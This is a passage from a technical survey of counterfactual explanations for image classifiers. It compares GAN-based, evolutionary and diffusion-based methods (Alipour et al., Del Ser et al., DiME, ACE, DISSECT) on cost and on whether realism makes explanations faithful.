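With a good image generator already trained, an explainer can keep the generator's weights fixed and search for codes that change f's prediction. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) does this with StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2's own training used a discriminator, but the explainer doesn't need one.

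They train a small network M to turn a code z into a new code ẑ for a face with requested attributes, such as a moustache. Each training step draws random codes and random requests, generates the new faces and runs an attribute classifier on them. M minimises

(error in the requested attributes) + γ · ‖ẑ − z‖

The second term keeps the new face close to the old one. It measures similarity to the input, not what f relies on, although Alipour and colleagues call this faithfulness.

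They then calculate a necessity score and a sufficiency score for each attribute. Suppose f rates 100 faces without a moustache as attractive, but changes its rating for 70 of them when the generator adds one. The necessity score for adding a moustache is 0.70, because the absence of a moustache was necessary for the original rating in 70% of cases. The sufficiency score is the proportion of faces rated as unattractive that f rates as attractive after a change.

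To test these scores, Alipour and colleagues explained a logistic regression model whose weights they knew. Being male, being bald and having a moustache counted against a face, and increasing these attributes had high necessity scores. Youth and heavy make-up counted in its favour, and increasing them had high sufficiency scores. This test gives more direct evidence of faithfulness than a realism score, but it favoured the method because the same attribute classifier supplied the regression's inputs and trained M. Alipour and colleagues don't compare the method with an adversarially trained explainer.

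M often changes several attributes at once. If adding make-up also makes a face look younger, the score for make-up includes the effect of looking younger. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these effects well.

A fixed generator also can't show a feature it never learned to generate, such as the retinal disease in the earlier StylEx comparison. In addition, Alipour and colleagues explain images that StyleGAN2 generated. To explain a real photograph, a user would first have to find a code that reproduces it, and the reproduction could lose details.

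Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, use an evolutionary search instead of training a new network for each f. The search repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They reuse an existing GAN, and for most tasks its discriminator, which originally helped train the generator, now scores how plausible each candidate is. The search also measures how much each candidate changes f's output and how much it changes the image's attributes.

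The resulting set leaves out any candidate if another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A user can therefore see both small, implausible changes and larger, realistic ones, whereas an adversarial loss fixes the trade-off between size and realism during training.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, so its training needs no opponent. It mixes an image x with random noise ε,

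x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

and trains a network to estimate ε from the result. The value of a_t falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where almost only noise remains. If a_t is 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, its estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each of many steps.

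The simplest way to use f is to add a small multiple of the gradient of log f(class) at every denoising step. This moves the image towards the requested class, and the next step removes unrealistic changes. Because f was trained on clean images, it should score the estimate of the clean image, not the noisy version. DiME, an early diffusion explainer, works roughly this way.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) presents ACE, which combines diffusion with an adversarial attack. The word "adversarial" refers here to an attack on f, not to a discriminator. ACE works in two stages:

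1. It adds noise to the photograph, removes it with the diffusion model and runs f on the result. It then follows f's gradient back through the denoising steps to the photograph and changes the pixels slightly. Repeating this produces a first version of the counterfactual.
2. It uses the diffusion model again to remove artefacts from this version, and keeps the original pixels where little has changed.

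The first stage addresses the faint patterns described in the previous section. Denoising tends to erase them, so a change has to survive denoising to affect f's score. The first version can still contain artefacts unlike anything in real images, and the second stage removes them. But like a discriminator, the diffusion model learns from data, so it can introduce features that f ignores.

For graphs, the noise can be random additions and deletions of edges. D4Explainer, a 2023 method, trains a network to undo them and adds a loss that rewards a change in f's answer. The diffusion explainer for class-level examples mentioned earlier uses similar noise.

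### Speed and training

The approaches differ greatly in how much work they do before and during an explanation.

| Method | Source of realism | Training for a new f | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Discriminator | Encoder, generator and discriminator | One pass through the encoder and generator |
| Alipour and colleagues | Fixed StyleGAN2 | Network M | One pass through M and the generator |
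| Del Ser and colleagues | Fixed GAN | None | 5,000 candidates |
| ACE | Fixed diffusion model | None | About 500 denoising steps |

ACE is 3.6 times as fast as an earlier method, but each of its explanations still takes hundreds of passes through a large network. Adversarial training is therefore easiest to justify when many of one classifier's decisions need quick explanations.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained and evaluated all their models in about 1,000 hours on a mix of graphics processors. Their main comparisons include 17 models, so the average is at most about 60 hours each. If a search took one minute per image, a generator that took 60 hours to train would save time only after about 3,600 explanations. An auditor examining 50 decisions would do better with a search, provided a suitable pretrained model exists.

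Adversarial training also needs tuning for each dataset. On CelebA and 3D Shapes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues updated the discriminator at every step and the generator at every fifth. On SynthDerm, they did the reverse and doubled the weight of the adversarial loss. If one network learns much faster than the other, the generator may stop receiving a useful signal.

A generator can also produce too little variety. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained new classifiers only on generated SynthDerm images and tested them on real ones. These classifiers recognised 61% to 64% of the real melanomas, compared with at least 95% for a classifier trained on real images. The generated melanomas probably didn't cover all the forms in the data.

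### Does more realism make an explanation more faithful?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the size of the GAN in DISSECT, their extension of the method by Singla and colleagues. They also trained a version with only the adversarial loss.

| Version | FID | Accuracy at telling real from generated | Correlation between requested and actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 7.4 | 49% | 0.00 |
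| Full method, normal size | 42.1 | 49% | 0.84 |
| Full method, small | 51.0 | 99% | 0.82 |
| Full method, smallest | 111.0 | 100% | 0.00 |

The version with only the adversarial loss produces the most realistic images, but its output is unrelated to the requested score. The small version's images are easy to recognise as fake, yet the correlation is almost as high as at normal size. However, the average squared error rises from 0.047 to 0.085. The FID of 42.1 is doubtful, because the main CelebA results give 11.1 for what appears to be the same model.

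These figures measure model agreement, and f can give the requested score for an image that doesn't show everything f relies on. An experiment with 3D Shapes comes closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers trained f to recognise images in which the object was red or the floor was cyan, so a complete explanation had to show both. The method of Singla and colleagues found only one. A modified version that could make two kinds of change used both to show the same feature.

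DISSECT found both features because it has an additional network, R, which takes the original and altered images and predicts which kind of change the generator made. If two kinds of change look alike, R can't distinguish them and the generator's loss rises. All three methods produced images that the realism classifier couldn't distinguish from real ones, so greater realism can't explain why DISSECT gave the more complete explanation.

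The SynthDerm results support the same conclusion. DISSECT's FID was slightly worse than that of Singla and colleagues' method (27.5 against 23.8), but DISSECT revealed that surgical markings might influence the classifier f. These markings were more common in the melanoma images in the training data than in the benign ones. However, the change that added markings also altered the colour, so f may have responded to the colour instead. The researchers also chose the number of changes in advance, which is harder when nobody knows how many features f uses.

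Del Ser and colleagues show how plausibility can influence which features appear in an explanation. They searched for versions of one man's photograph that a gender classifier would label as female. Small changes with a strong effect on f were generally implausible. The plausible versions tended to add glasses or a smile, while the versions with the strongest effect on f added long blond hair. If this pattern holds for other photographs, requiring more realism would favour glasses and smiles over long blond hair, even though the hair affects f most. The evidence comes from one photograph and the researchers' visual impression of the results.

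The goal of another experiment was to turn a photograph of a fiddler crab into an image that a classifier would label as pyjamas. None of the candidates was both clearly plausible and very effective. The plausible ones still had crab legs, while the others took little from pyjamas except their colours. A discriminator that rejected implausible images would have hidden the classifier's response to those colours.

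The plausibility score also depends on the training data. When Del Ser and colleagues altered a handwritten 4, most of the counterfactuals were incomplete digits. They then added a class of partly erased digits to the dataset and repeated the search. The new counterfactuals were plausible by the enlarged dataset's standards, although they didn't look like digits to the researchers.
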